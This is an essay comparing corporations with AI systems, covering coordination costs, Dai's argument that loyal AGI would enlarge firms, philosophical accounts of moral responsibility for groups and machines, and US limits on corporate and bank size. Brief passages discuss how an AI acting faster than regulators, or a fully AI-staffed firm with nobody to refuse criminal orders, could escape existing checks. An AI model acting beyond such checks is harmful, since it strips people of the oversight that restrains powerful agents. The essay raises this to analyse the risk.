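A company can act only through people, who have their own interests and consciences. They can refuse an order, carry it out badly, resign or tell a journalist. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Managers also bear some risks personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, shareholders would get most of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder could go to prison.

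Staff can restrain a company without making it more cautious. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Runciman, speaking soon after the dismissal, thought that some board members feared AI could kill everyone and found Altman too interested in making money. If he was right, the staff made the people with formal control of the company reverse a decision that favoured caution.

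Coordination costs are what a firm spends getting its people to work together, including the costs of meetings, supervision, internal politics and misunderstandings. They grow faster than the number of staff. Ten employees form 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. Most pairs never need to speak because companies have departments and managers, but these cost money too.

Competition and law constrain corporations from outside. A company that wastes money or angers its customers may lose business to another firm, and one that breaks the law can be fined or have its executives taken to court. These checks work partly because companies are slow. A government that takes a year to respond may still be in time to stop a merger, but it would be too late to stop an AI system that could carry out a comparable plan in an afternoon.

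### What if AI does the work?

These differences assume that companies consist of people. Stross noted that firms keep an employee only until software can do the job more efficiently. If AI replaces most of the staff, a company could lose several of its limits at once.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, would affect the size of firms. Many industries already favour large firms, because a larger firm can spread a fixed cost, such as the design of a computer chip, over more customers, and a network is more useful when more people are on it. If the only steel producer in a country merged with the only railway, the railway could also get its steel at cost instead of paying a monopolist's mark-up. According to Dai, companies still stop growing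 at some point because coordination costs rise to match these gains.

Suppose each new employee brings a firm $100,000 a year more than their salary, but costs it $100 a year in coordination for every colleague already there. The 101st employee still adds $90,000 a year, but the 1,001st adds nothing, so the firm stops growing. Real firms grow much larger because hierarchies save them much of this cost, but coordination costs still limit their growth in the same way.

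Dai argues that most of this cost comes from differences in what people want. Employees hide bad news, compete for promotion and exaggerate the budgets they need, so the firm has to pay others to check on them. Copies of one AI that all tried to do what the chief executive wanted could ask each other for the truth. Bostrom made a similar point earlier in *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI would have "no disgruntled employees" for competitors to poach or bribe. The same loyalty would remove a safeguard, because nobody would refuse or report a criminal order.

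Dai thinks the most efficient economy might be one in which a single AI controls everything. He thinks some countries might see this, nationalise their industries and put them all under one system, and that other countries would then have to follow or fall behind.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for AI that reliably does what its owner intends. One of his objections was that people who want the same thing still have to understand each other. In his experience, large companies struggled because the overall plan was too large and complicated for any employee to grasp. In the example above, if conflicting interests account for $90 of the $100 and explanation for the other $10, loyal AI workers would raise the limit from about 1,000 employees to about 10,000 but not remove it. Shah later agreed that conflicting interests are the larger cost. Dai remained unsure, because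 the economist Robin Hanson had observed that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

Shah also doubted that one general AI would do all the work. The researcher Eric Drexler had instead described a future with many specialised AI services. Services built for different purposes could have conflicting aims, as employees do. Dai replied that firms would then have a reason to replace the services with a single general system. Dai's argument depends on a general system being feasible and at least nearly as good at each job as the specialised ones.

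Shah also objected that governments already block mergers that would create excessive market power. Dai answered that they do so partly because inefficient monopolies make a country poorer, and that this motive would fade if giant firms became efficient. He also suspected that competition law might not cover a merger between monopolies in unrelated industries. But he conceded that voters who fear concentrated power would still press for limits, whatever economists thought of the efficiency gains. Shah concluded that the greater danger was a government that controlled such an AI and no longer answered to its people.

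They also disagreed about rivalry between countries. Shah accepted that the threat of war would push governments towards centralisation, but otherwise saw no mechanism that would make less efficient countries disappear. Dai expected them to survive but to lose influence. He recalled that many people in the West had supported central planning when it seemed the Soviet economy might overtake theirs, and admitted that this example also showed the risk of predicting the future from theory.

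Easier coordination also does not favour any particular firm if all its rivals get it at the same time. It could produce a few very large firms that still compete, instead of one that controls everything. Dai's reasoning gives good reason to expect larger firms if AI becomes capable and loyal enough, but ending up with a single firm would also require weak laws, or one firm or country having a long lead.

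### Restrain both, fear neither or treat them differently

One possible conclusion is that society should restrain both corporations and AI. This assumes that present checks on companies are too weak, and that AI would be dangerous for the same reason, as a powerful agent with a narrow goal and little outside control. It does not require companies to be superintelligent, because superagency is enough to do great harm. Supporters of this view must also weigh the benefits, since Runciman credits states and corporations with much of the growth in wealth and life expectancy over the past two centuries, and tighter limits might have reduced those gains.

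Others argue that we need not fear either one, because companies have pursued profit for centuries and made humanity richer. This argument holds only if whatever kept companies manageable will also keep AI manageable. Companies are manageable largely because they are slow, depend on human staff and face rivals of similar ability, and a superintelligent AI might have none of these limits. A case for expecting AI to be safe would therefore need evidence about AI itself.

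People who would treat corporations and AI differently must assume that the differences between them affect how well others can control them, but they can still disagree about which is worse. Chiang fears companies more, though to justify that he would need a separate argument that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Arbital's list of differences supports the opposite view, since an AI that thinks faster than people can react and cooperates perfectly with its own copies would be harder to stop than any company. This view is better supported if the companies depend on people and the AI really has those abilities.

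The distinction between corporations and AI systems becomes harder to apply as companies automate. A bank with 50,000 employees and a bank with 50 employees and a million copies of one AI model could have the same licence, assets and revenue. A criminal order might have to get past hundreds of people who could refuse it at the first bank, but perhaps two or three at the second.

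## Does enough power make something a moral agent?

If a bank run mostly by copies of an AI model ruined its customers, they would want to know who was to blame. With so few employees, there might be nobody whose part in the decision seemed large enough. Many people would then say that anything with so much power, whether the bank or the AI itself, should answer for what it does. That reaction can rest on any of three claims:

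- Power makes its holder a moral agent, meaning an agent that can understand moral reasons and act on them.
- Power gives greater duties to someone who is already a moral agent.
- Power gives other people a reason to treat its holder as responsible, whether or not the holder understands anything.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. A strong swimmer may have a greater duty than a weak one to rescue a drowning child, although both understand equally well that the child needs help. A court may fine a company to make it more careful without asking whether a company can understand anything.

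### A hurricane, an infant king and a trading program

A hurricane can flatten a city, and people cannot stop it even by working together, but nobody thinks it has done wrong. Someone who believes that power creates moral agency could reply that only agents have power in the relevant sense, so cases closer to agency are a better test.

Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nine months old, and a council of nobles governed in his name, so perhaps the power belonged to the council. Suppose instead that a four-year-old king had courtiers who obeyed his every word. He could get what he wanted, and even have a man killed, but he would barely understand what he had ordered. Inheriting a second kingdom would give him more power without improving his understanding.

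On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It did not register that it had already filled the customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The program had something like a goal and affected everyone who traded the same shares, but it had no way to evaluate whether it ought to stop.

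More power would not have made any of these a moral agent. Moral agency also does not require much power, since a prisoner in solitary confinement still knows right from wrong.

Power can still be evidence of moral agency, depending on how the holder got it. Winning an election or running an oil company usually takes some understanding of what others want and resent, and moral understanding draws on the same abilities. But the evidence is weak because, as Scott Alexander told Chiang, knowing what people value is different from having a reason to act on it.

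### What makes a company an agent?

The philosopher Christian List has developed a detailed account of how something other than a human being could be responsible. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) starts with intentional agency, which has three conditions: the agent represents how things are, has goals for how it would like things to be, and can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, guided by its representations. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes there to get it meets all three.

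These conditions are easy to meet. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) allows that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting them, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. A thermostat is therefore a better candidate for agency than a hurricane, even though it has almost no power.

Many people think that companies have goals only in a manner of speaking. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that to ascribe a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the group's members. List replies with an argument from what scientists need in their explanations:

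1. Social scientists cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave without treating them as intentional agents.
2. If scientists need a property to explain how something behaves, they have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
3. So there is a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are intentional agents.

The second premise rests on the same grounds as physicists' belief in gravity. To support the first premise, List points to economists, who model a firm as an agent that maximises profit, and to Cold War theorists, who modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. The argument does not cover every group. Treating pedestrians in a street as one agent does not explain their movements any better, and when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers.

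The first premise can be challenged case by case. Economists sometimes explain a firm's actions better by looking at the people inside it, such as managers who buy up rivals because running a larger firm pays them more. List can accept this, because he calls the justification provisional and allows for deep disagreement among a group's members. But the case for calling a firm an agent then depends on how unified it is, and a large firm may be less unified than a small one.

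### Who was responsible for the *Herald of Free Enterprise*?

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut. Captains had earlier asked the operator, Townsend Thoresen, for a warning light, and one manager had replied by asking whether they also needed a light to tell them if the crewman was awake and sober.

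An inquiry found terrible safety standards throughout the company, which was, in words that List quotes, "infected with the disease of sloppiness". In 1990, prosecutors put the company (by then renamed) and seven people on trial for manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter but ordered an acquittal, because the law required prosecutors to find a senior individual who was personally guilty. Parliament relaxed that requirement in 2007.

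Philosophers call this kind of shortfall a responsibility gap. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's definition. A gap arises when something that can act, but that nobody regards as a bearer of responsibility, does something that nobody else is fully responsible for, and a normal human being would have been responsible for doing the same thing.

List thinks the company may well have been to blame, but he denies that the gap left by blaming only individuals proves it. Such gaps are undesirable, but that doesn't show that a group can be responsible, because morality may simply contain gaps. If a hurricane causes enormous damage for which no person is much to blame, that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. List also imagines a stampede in a town centre in which people are hurt but no one is to blame. The pedestrians converged in a way no one could have foreseen, and neither they nor the police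 did anything wrong.

The company was responsible only if it was, in Pettit's phrase, "fit to be held responsible". List gives three conditions for this. The entity must be a moral agent, able to judge its own choices as right or wrong and to respond to those judgements. It must have the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it. And it must control which option it takes. Only the last condition involves power, because an agent with no influence over an outcome cannot be responsible for it.

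| | Moral agency | Information | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | None, since it isn't an agent at all | None | None |
| King aged four | Hardly any | Hardly any | Yes, as long as the courtiers obey |
| Knight Capital's program | None | It did not register the orders it had filled | It could not weigh stopping against going on |
| Ferry company | Depends on its procedures | Yes, because captains had told managers about the danger | Yes, because it could have fitted the lights |

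It is doubtful whether the ferry company Townsend Thoresen was a moral agent. According to List, a well-organised company can make moral judgements through procedures such as compliance departments and ethics committees. Outsiders can then exchange moral reasons with it, which makes it what Pettit calls "conversable". Townsend Thoresen met safety warnings with sarcasm, so it may have lacked any such procedure. The awkward result is that the worse a company organises itself, the less morally responsible it becomes. List's solution is that if Townsend Thoresen fell short of the conditions for moral agency, it should never have been allowed to run ferries.

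List uses a court of three judges to show that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members believes. This is his answer to the objection that a company does only what its members do, so any blame must belong to them. The judges have to decide whether someone broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if he did the act in question, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to a different question and yes to the other two, so each thinks the defendant is not liable. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so if the court votes on the questions one by one and draws its conclusion from the results, it finds him liable.

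Members can still share the blame. List assigns it to those who knowingly carried out the group's action, authorised it or designed the organisation, but he sees no reason why their shares must add up to all of the blame. He makes the same argument about AI. A developer is part of a system's causal history, much as parents are part of their children's, but parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do.

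### Critics of the comparison

In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (2019), Bhargava and Velasquez argue that companies are a poor model for AI, because a company consists of people and acts only through them, whereas an AI system does neither. If every member of a racist organisation gave up their racist beliefs, they argue, the members would begin to remove its racist policies. But if a racist programmer wrote a program that approves mortgages and later changed his mind, the program would continue as before.

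The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a bank can keep using an old lending formula for years after everyone who believed in it has left. Still, the staff could change the formula once they noticed its effects, and the mortgage program could not change itself for that reason.

Bhargava and Velasquez also doubt that companies are responsible at all. They argue that if the people who carried out a harmful act are to blame for it, then the company had no choice, because it can only do what its members make it do, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist controls. If none of those people are to blame, the company's bad intentions are still not enough to make it responsible, because the intentions have to cause the harm in the right way. They imagine a mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms mistakes a real gun for a toy,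 fires it and kills the rival. The boss did not commit the murder, even though he wanted exactly this result.

They add that under existing theories a company can never have an excuse. If a foreign government planted an agent inside BP who caused an oil spill, BP would surely not be to blame. List's conditions seem to excuse BP in this case, since a company that could not have known about the saboteur lacked both information and control. The ferry company had no such excuse, and it is also hard to describe as a victim of its members. Its managers acted within routines the company had built up over years, and List would say those routines are part of the company.

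In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that groups or machines bear responsibility, for different reasons in each case. They concede that a group can hold attitudes that none of its members hold, as in the case of the three judges. But the members set up the group to serve their own purposes and chose the procedure that produces such results. The members also remain in control of their own contributions, so ultimate responsibility stays with them.

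Robots can eventually act without continuous human control, so that argument does not cover them. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers may one day give a robot every ability that moral agency requires, including consciousness and emotions. They think this would still not be enough, because it also matters how an agent came by its values. They use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and endorses it when she reflects, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that every robot is in Beth's position. It may learn a great deal for itself, but engineers have to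 give it some goal before it can learn anything, and it cannot get rid of that goal.

People did not choose their genes or their upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that a person can revise inherited values. They imagine a soldier's son who works as a mercenary, is sickened by the killing and becomes a peace activist. But they also say that the source of the compulsion need not be an agent. If so, the drives that evolution gave humans might count as compelled too, since nobody can decide to stop minding pain. Their argument is more convincing against a machine whose goals are permanently fixed than against one that could examine and change them.

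Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, takes a position between List and these critics. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling what they want. Someone who willingly harms another person may be to blame even if a manipulator secretly left them only a choice of ways to do it, but not if the manipulator planted the desire to do harm. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like planting the desire. A company's founders design it too, but it can still be responsible because it draws on the free choices of its human members. He allows that a machine might also be responsible if its designers specified its goals only very loosely.

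The bank with a few dozen employees and a million AI copies is a difficult case for this view, because it has human members but they make few of its decisions. Some philosophers have suggested that people and machines can form a hybrid agent, whose artificial parts carry some of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, arguing that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. The bank's employees and owners would then bear all the blame for what it does, or nobody would.

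### Do language models meet the conditions?

In his papers, List treats the responsibility of AI systems as an empirical matter. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) extends the discussion to free will, which many people consider a precondition for responsibility. List defines free will as intentional agency, real alternatives to choose from, and control over the resulting action. An agent has control if its intentions make the difference to what it does. Someone who raises an arm to vote would not have raised it without the intention to vote, whereas a sleepwalker's movements don't depend on an intention in this way.

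Language models may fail at the first step. They can give inconsistent answers to the same question when it is worded differently, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List replies, citing Levinstein and Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so training could produce internal states that work as beliefs. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual components in language models that reliably encoded places and dates.

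List also thinks that deterministic software can have free will. A cell-by-cell description of a brain includes no choices, but psychologists and judges explain people's actions by their choices. He thinks an AI system has free will in a practically useful sense if the best explanation of what it does refers to its goals and options. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied this test in a 2025 study. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the study concluded that two agents powered by language models meet all three conditions. One plays the video game Minecraft, and the other is an imaginary military drone.

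Keshet (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that responsibility requires commitment, which in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that reads wrong has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are like this. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of one, and picks from them partly at random. A random event is not an action that the model has taken as its own, though it can look like a choice. In his view, models that write out their reasoning before they answer do the same thing at greater length.

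Keshet describes a model as learning only to predict human text, but developers now train leading models in a later stage too, by having them generate whole answers and rewarding the better ones. This gives the models something closer to goals, though Hakli and Mäkelä would object that engineers chose the rewards. Keshet and List disagree mainly about the level at which to describe a system. Keshet infers from how a model produces each word that it does not deliberate, and List would answer that neurons do not deliberate either. Experiments alone may not settle the matter, because it is hard to say what observation could show that a state means something to the system itself.

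Even if List is right about free will, those three conditions do not establish moral agency, because none of them requires the ability to judge right and wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation and concern for others. One difficulty is that a model can respond from several incompatible moral perspectives and may have no stable one of its own. Barristers also argue for whichever side hires them, so this ability alone does not rule out moral agency. It matters more whether a moral view guides the model's actions, and a fluent essay on ethics is poor evidence that one does.

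Other critics think moral agency also requires consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. The paper accepts List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and warns that companies could use them to shift blame onto their software. Courtenage doubts that responsibility requires consciousness, because people boycott a company that pollutes a river even though they know it feels nothing. But a boycott shows only that people treat the company as responsible, which they may do for practical reasons.

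*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) observes that both camps assume a system either has or lacks the properties that make up agency. If those properties come in degrees, as List says intentional agency does, then moral agency, like power, has no sharp boundary.

### Treating something as responsible

Parents sometimes blame a child who is not yet fully responsible, partly so that the child will learn to think ahead. List and Pettit argue similarly that holding organisations responsible may lead them to develop the procedures that moral agency requires. Pettit adds that if companies could not be held responsible, people would have an incentive to do wrong through them. He also argues that shareholders have a reason to watch managers more closely if they lose money when the company does wrong.

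These reasons are stronger for powerful organisations, because more people suffer when nobody restrains them, but weaker for AI. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that an AI system has no shareholders or staff who might learn from its punishment. They ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for a death, and whether someone should infect it with a virus to punish it. They also cite the objection that punishing a company is collective punishment, which hurts cleaners and customers who did nothing wrong.

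Based on his theory, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, such as medicine, finance and war, only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or a legal representative has taken on full responsibility for it. Similarly, powerful organisations would have to show that they have suitable procedures before they received a licence. Companies or AI systems could also need insurance or other funds to pay compensation. List wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

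He describes two ways to build a moral agent. Engineers could program moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, although nobody has managed to write down all of morality. Or they could train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for any harm even if they were not careless. Whether an AI system should also become a legal person is a separate question.

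In the terms of the Seveso rules, List's proposal is a permit requirement. Whether a system needs a permit depends on the setting in which someone uses it, and only indirectly on its capability. A simple program that controls a dialysis machine would probably need a licence, even though a highly capable chess program would not.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, finds this too onerous. Medical AI may soon diagnose patients more accurately than doctors, who also make many mistakes, without being anything like a moral agent. Banning it for that reason would lead to avoidable deaths, and regulators can test the system and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The comment also criticises the alternative of transferring liability. The gap exists because no human is fully to blame, so strict liability makes someone pay for more than their share. List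 himself says that nobody should fill a gap merely for the sake of filling it. If the company that made the system pays, ordinary corporate responsibility already covers the harm, and AI needs no special rule. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate injured patients without blaming anyone.

The objection to requiring moral AI is persuasive for a system that reads X-rays, where the right answer does not depend on moral judgement, but weaker for a military drone that has to decide whether someone is surrendering. Strict liability is also less unfair to a company that chooses to sell a system, profits from it and knows the terms in advance than to an engineer who worked carefully on one part. Insurance would compensate the victims, but it would weaken the maker's incentive to be careful unless makers of dangerous systems paid higher premiums.

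### Do the powerful have greater duties?

The claim that power brings greater duties is much easier to defend, because it assumes that the holder is already a moral agent. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people have a special responsibility towards anyone who is vulnerable to their actions and choices, and that this duty is stronger the more they can affect that person's interests. Goodin thought this explained the duties of parents, doctors and friends better than promises do, since a baby has made no agreement. On this view, the only employer in a town owes its workers more than one employer among fifty would.

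The main objection to basing duties on vulnerability is that it ignores how the vulnerability arose. If a man gambles away his savings and his rich sister is the only person who can help him, her duty grows with every bet he loses. Goodin accepts that someone may be at fault for needing help, but thinks that whoever can prevent the harm should still do so. He also wants to reduce dependence where one side controls something the other cannot do without. This brings him close to Pettit, who would add that a duty to be kind still leaves the workers dependent on their employer's conscience.

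David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) argues that being able to put a bad situation right is one of several connections that can give someone a duty to do so, alongside having caused the harm, being to blame for it and belonging to the same community as the victim. Miller thought a rule based only on ability was too simple. If someone is drowning off a crowded beach, that rule means the strongest swimmer should go in, even if that swimmer runs the greatest risk or is the one who always has to go. The rule also leaves out anyone who pushed the victim into the water.

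Critics object that Miller provides no formula for weighing these connections against each other. Suppose a small shipping firm causes an oil spill that it cannot afford to clean up, and a giant rival has the only suitable equipment nearby. It seems reasonable for the large firm to clean up the spill at once and for the small one to pay what it can later, but that is a judgement about the case, and Miller admits that his theory relies on such judgements. Legislators who want to base duties on size have the same difficulty, because a threshold based on size alone doesn't account for who caused the problem.

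Iris Marion Young was concerned with harms that have no obvious culprit, such as dangerous conditions in the factories that make cheap clothes. Shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments all contribute to them, mostly while following normal rules. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argued that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change the system, but that this is different from being to blame. How much each should do depends partly on their power. A large retailer, for example, can change how factories operate far more easily than a single shopper.

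In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's separating responsibility from blame. If a retailer has a duty to improve conditions this year and does nothing, by next year it has failed in that duty, and it is hard to see why people shouldn't blame it. Young feared that blame would make people defensive and less willing to cooperate. She also recognised that those with the most power to change a system often benefit from keeping it as it is, so she expected workers, students and consumers to pressure them.

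## How has the law limited the power of large companies?

Legislators have long written rules based on size alone, regardless of who caused a problem. For much of the nineteenth century, American states limited how large a business corporation could be. They later dropped those limits, and competition law did not replace them. In banking, US federal law still stops companies above a fixed share from buying others. The EU imposes extra duties on the largest online services.

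### When American states capped corporate size

The best-known account of the early limits comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's partial dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 US Supreme Court case. The case concerned a Florida law that charged shops an annual licence fee. An owner with one shop paid $5, while a chain with 100 shops in several counties paid an average of $33.65 per shop. The majority struck down the higher rates for chains that operated in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld the whole law, and explained why by describing how states had treated corporations in the past.

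Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that legislators had feared companies would lead to monopoly, subject workers to capital, and build up wealth without end because they could exist forever. At first, legislators granted charters sparingly. Later, general laws let anyone who met certain conditions form a company, but for a long time those conditions always included a maximum on authorised capital, the amount a company may raise by issuing shares.

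| State | Early limit | Last general limit | Year it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $50,000 or $100,000, depending on the business | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts | $5,000 to $200,000, depending on the business | $1 million for manufacturers | 1899 (1903 for some other businesses) |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 | $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $1 million | $5 million | 1919 |
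| Michigan | $100,000 | $50 million | 1921 |

New York's last limit would be worth very roughly $180 million today. Limits often differed by industry, apparently because legislators tried to let firms in each one grow large enough to be efficient.

Authorised capital was only a proxy for power. A profitable company could own far more than its shareholders had paid in, and the figure did not measure how many workers or customers depended on the company. Other rules made the caps harder to avoid. States restricted how much a corporation could borrow and usually let it exist for only 20, 30 or 50 years. They also barred corporations from owning shares in other corporations, so nobody could combine many small companies under one parent.

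According to Brandeis, the leading industrial states dropped the caps because companies could incorporate elsewhere, not because the states had stopped worrying about size. Smaller states wanted the fees from granting charters and removed their own safeguards to attract business, in what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence, but of laxity". New Jersey explicitly allowed companies to incorporate there and do all their business in other states. In 1892, New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. In the first seven months of 1899, 1,336 corporations formed under New Jersey law, with a total authorised capital of more than $2 billion. The seven largest industrial combinations in 1904 were all New Jersey companies.

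His dates fit that explanation well for New York and Massachusetts but less well for Michigan, which kept raising its limit for decades before abolishing it. Some legislators may therefore simply have accepted that modern factories needed more capital. Vermont tried a compromise in 1911, allowing companies to have more than $10 million in capital unless a judge of the state's supreme court thought this would tend to create a monopoly or restrain competition.

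A state could cap its own corporations, but the cap achieved little while companies from other states could do the same business there. Brandeis thought each state had the power to keep such companies out of trade within its borders. A state that used that power would have lost investment as well as fees.

### Why antitrust law asks about conduct

In 1890, the year New York removed its cap, Congress passed the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopoly. It forbids monopolising, as well as agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court used it in 1911 to break up Standard Oil, which had driven competitors out of business by methods that one judge called brutal.

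The government then tried to break up U.S. Steel, which J. P. Morgan had formed in 1901 by combining several competing companies. It argued that the company's power was illegal whether or not the company used it. In *United States v. U.S. Steel* (1920), the US Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three. It held that "the law does not make mere size an offense", that unused power is not an offense either, and that the government had to show overt acts.

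The evidence weakened the government's case against U.S. Steel. The company had at times agreed on prices with its competitors, but it had stopped before the government sued. About 200 of its roughly 40,000 customers testified, and the government called none to say that the company had dictated prices. Competitors did copy its prices, which the government took as a sign of power. Justice Joseph McKenna answered that the same firms could not both be suffering under the company and growing rich by imitating it. He also asked where the government's reasoning would end, since it seemed strange for the law to urge firms to compete and then punish one for winning.

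McKenna's first answer is weaker than it seems, because a firm that copies a dominant rival's high prices has no reason to complain about them. Customers do have a reason, so their silence was better evidence. Pettit would still object that contented customers depended on U.S. Steel's restraint. Republican philosophers call this dependence domination, and American antitrust law leaves it out because the Court refused to treat it as an injury.

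Later judges took the same view. *Size Barrier in Merger Law* finds it in three major cases. Its author knew of no later decision that openly rejected it, but he was a lawyer for Swift & Company, the meat packer that had lost one of those cases, so he had an interest in this reading. The third case, against the aluminium maker Alcoa in 1945, comes closest to a numerical test. Judge Learned Hand thought that 90 per cent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 per cent was doubtful and that 33 per cent was certainly not enough. He also wrote that the law must not punish a competitor for winning. Alcoa lost partly because it had repeatedly expanded its capacity before any newcomer could meet the growing demand.

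Merger law relies more heavily on numbers, though these measure market shares. Regulators use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 1,200. Five equal firms score 2,000, and a merger of two raises that to 2,800. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) reports that the Department of Justice then accepted scores of up to 2,500 in most industries but only 1,800 in banking. New guidelines in December 2023 lowered the general figure to 1,800. If a merger leaves the score above that level and adds more than 100 points, regulators presume it is harmful, though the firms can try to show that it isn't. A merger between the only two bakeries in a small town could fail this test, while a conglomerate might buy a hundred firms in a hundred different markets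 without ever approaching the threshold.

### Two 10 per cent limits in American banking

Federal law sets two harder limits for banks. The first comes from the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which opened the way to banking across state lines. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may not let a banking group buy a bank in another state if the buyer would then control more than 10 per cent of the deposits in all the country's insured banks. The limit within a single state is normally 30 per cent, but the state can change it. Duane Morris' *Bank Mergers Under The Riegle-Neal Act* (2026), a law firm's guide published on 1 December, lists the national and state limits among the current conditions for these deals.

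Nobody derived the 10 per cent figure from evidence, according to Cox, a critic quoted in *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks*. No bank held even 5 per cent in 1994, so Congress thought 10 was generous. Another contributor, Philo, replies that banks aren't directly comparable to other companies because stability matters so much in banking. This is a good reason for a stricter limit on banks than on shoe shops, but it would justify 8 or 12 per cent equally well.

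Congress added the second limit after the financial crisis of 2008. Under the US Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a financial company may not merge with or take over another company if it would then have more than 10 per cent of the liabilities of all financial companies. For an American bank, the law defines these liabilities by a formula:

liabilities = risk-weighted assets − regulatory capital

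In risk-weighted assets, a risky loan counts in full and a safe government bond counts for little or nothing. Regulatory capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's does. The result is closer to a measure of what others could lose than of size. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) put the total for the whole sector at about $23.85 trillion, so the limit is about $2.38 trillion until the end of June 2027.

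The two laws have different aims. FSOC (2011), a council of American financial regulators, said the limit on liabilities was meant to promote financial stability and address the perception that some institutions are "too big to fail", meaning the government would have to rescue them. A limit on each company's share of liabilities is an odd choice for this purpose, because it has no effect if all financial companies grow at the same rate, even though each failure would then do more damage.

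### Growing by winning customers or by buying a rival

Both limits apply only to acquisitions. Suppose a bank has deposits of $1,700 billion and wants another $200 billion. The FDIC, which insures American deposits, reports that the country's insured institutions had $18,438 billion in domestic deposits at the end of 2025. The bank's share is therefore 9.2 per cent, and the limit is about $1,844 billion.

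| How the bank gets the deposits | Its deposits | National total | Its share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a healthy bank in another state | $1,900 billion | $18,438 billion | 10.3% | Forbidden |
| Wins customers from other banks | $1,900 billion | $18,438 billion | 10.3% | Lawful |
| Attracts money from outside the banking system | $1,900 billion | $18,638 billion | 10.2% | Lawful |
| Buys the same bank when it is about to fail | $1,900 billion | $18,438 billion | 10.3% | The regulator may allow it |

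After winning those customers, the bank could keep opening branches until it had 15 or 20 per cent of deposits, but it could not buy even a tiny healthy bank in another state. The limit on liabilities might not affect it. If it had risk-weighted assets of $2,000 billion and capital of $300 billion, its liabilities under the formula would be $1,700 billion, leaving room for almost $685 billion more.

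JPMorgan Chase has followed roughly this path. Fortune (2023) reported that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had all been over the deposit limit since 2014, partly because of banks they bought during the financial crisis. Chase, JPMorgan's retail business, has opened more than a thousand branches in a programme that began in 2018. JPMorgan Chase's *2025 Annual Report* puts its share of national retail deposits at 11.1 per cent, two percentage points more than in 2019, though the bank's own measure differs from the one in the statute. Its goal is 15 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants to Open 160 Branches in 2026*.

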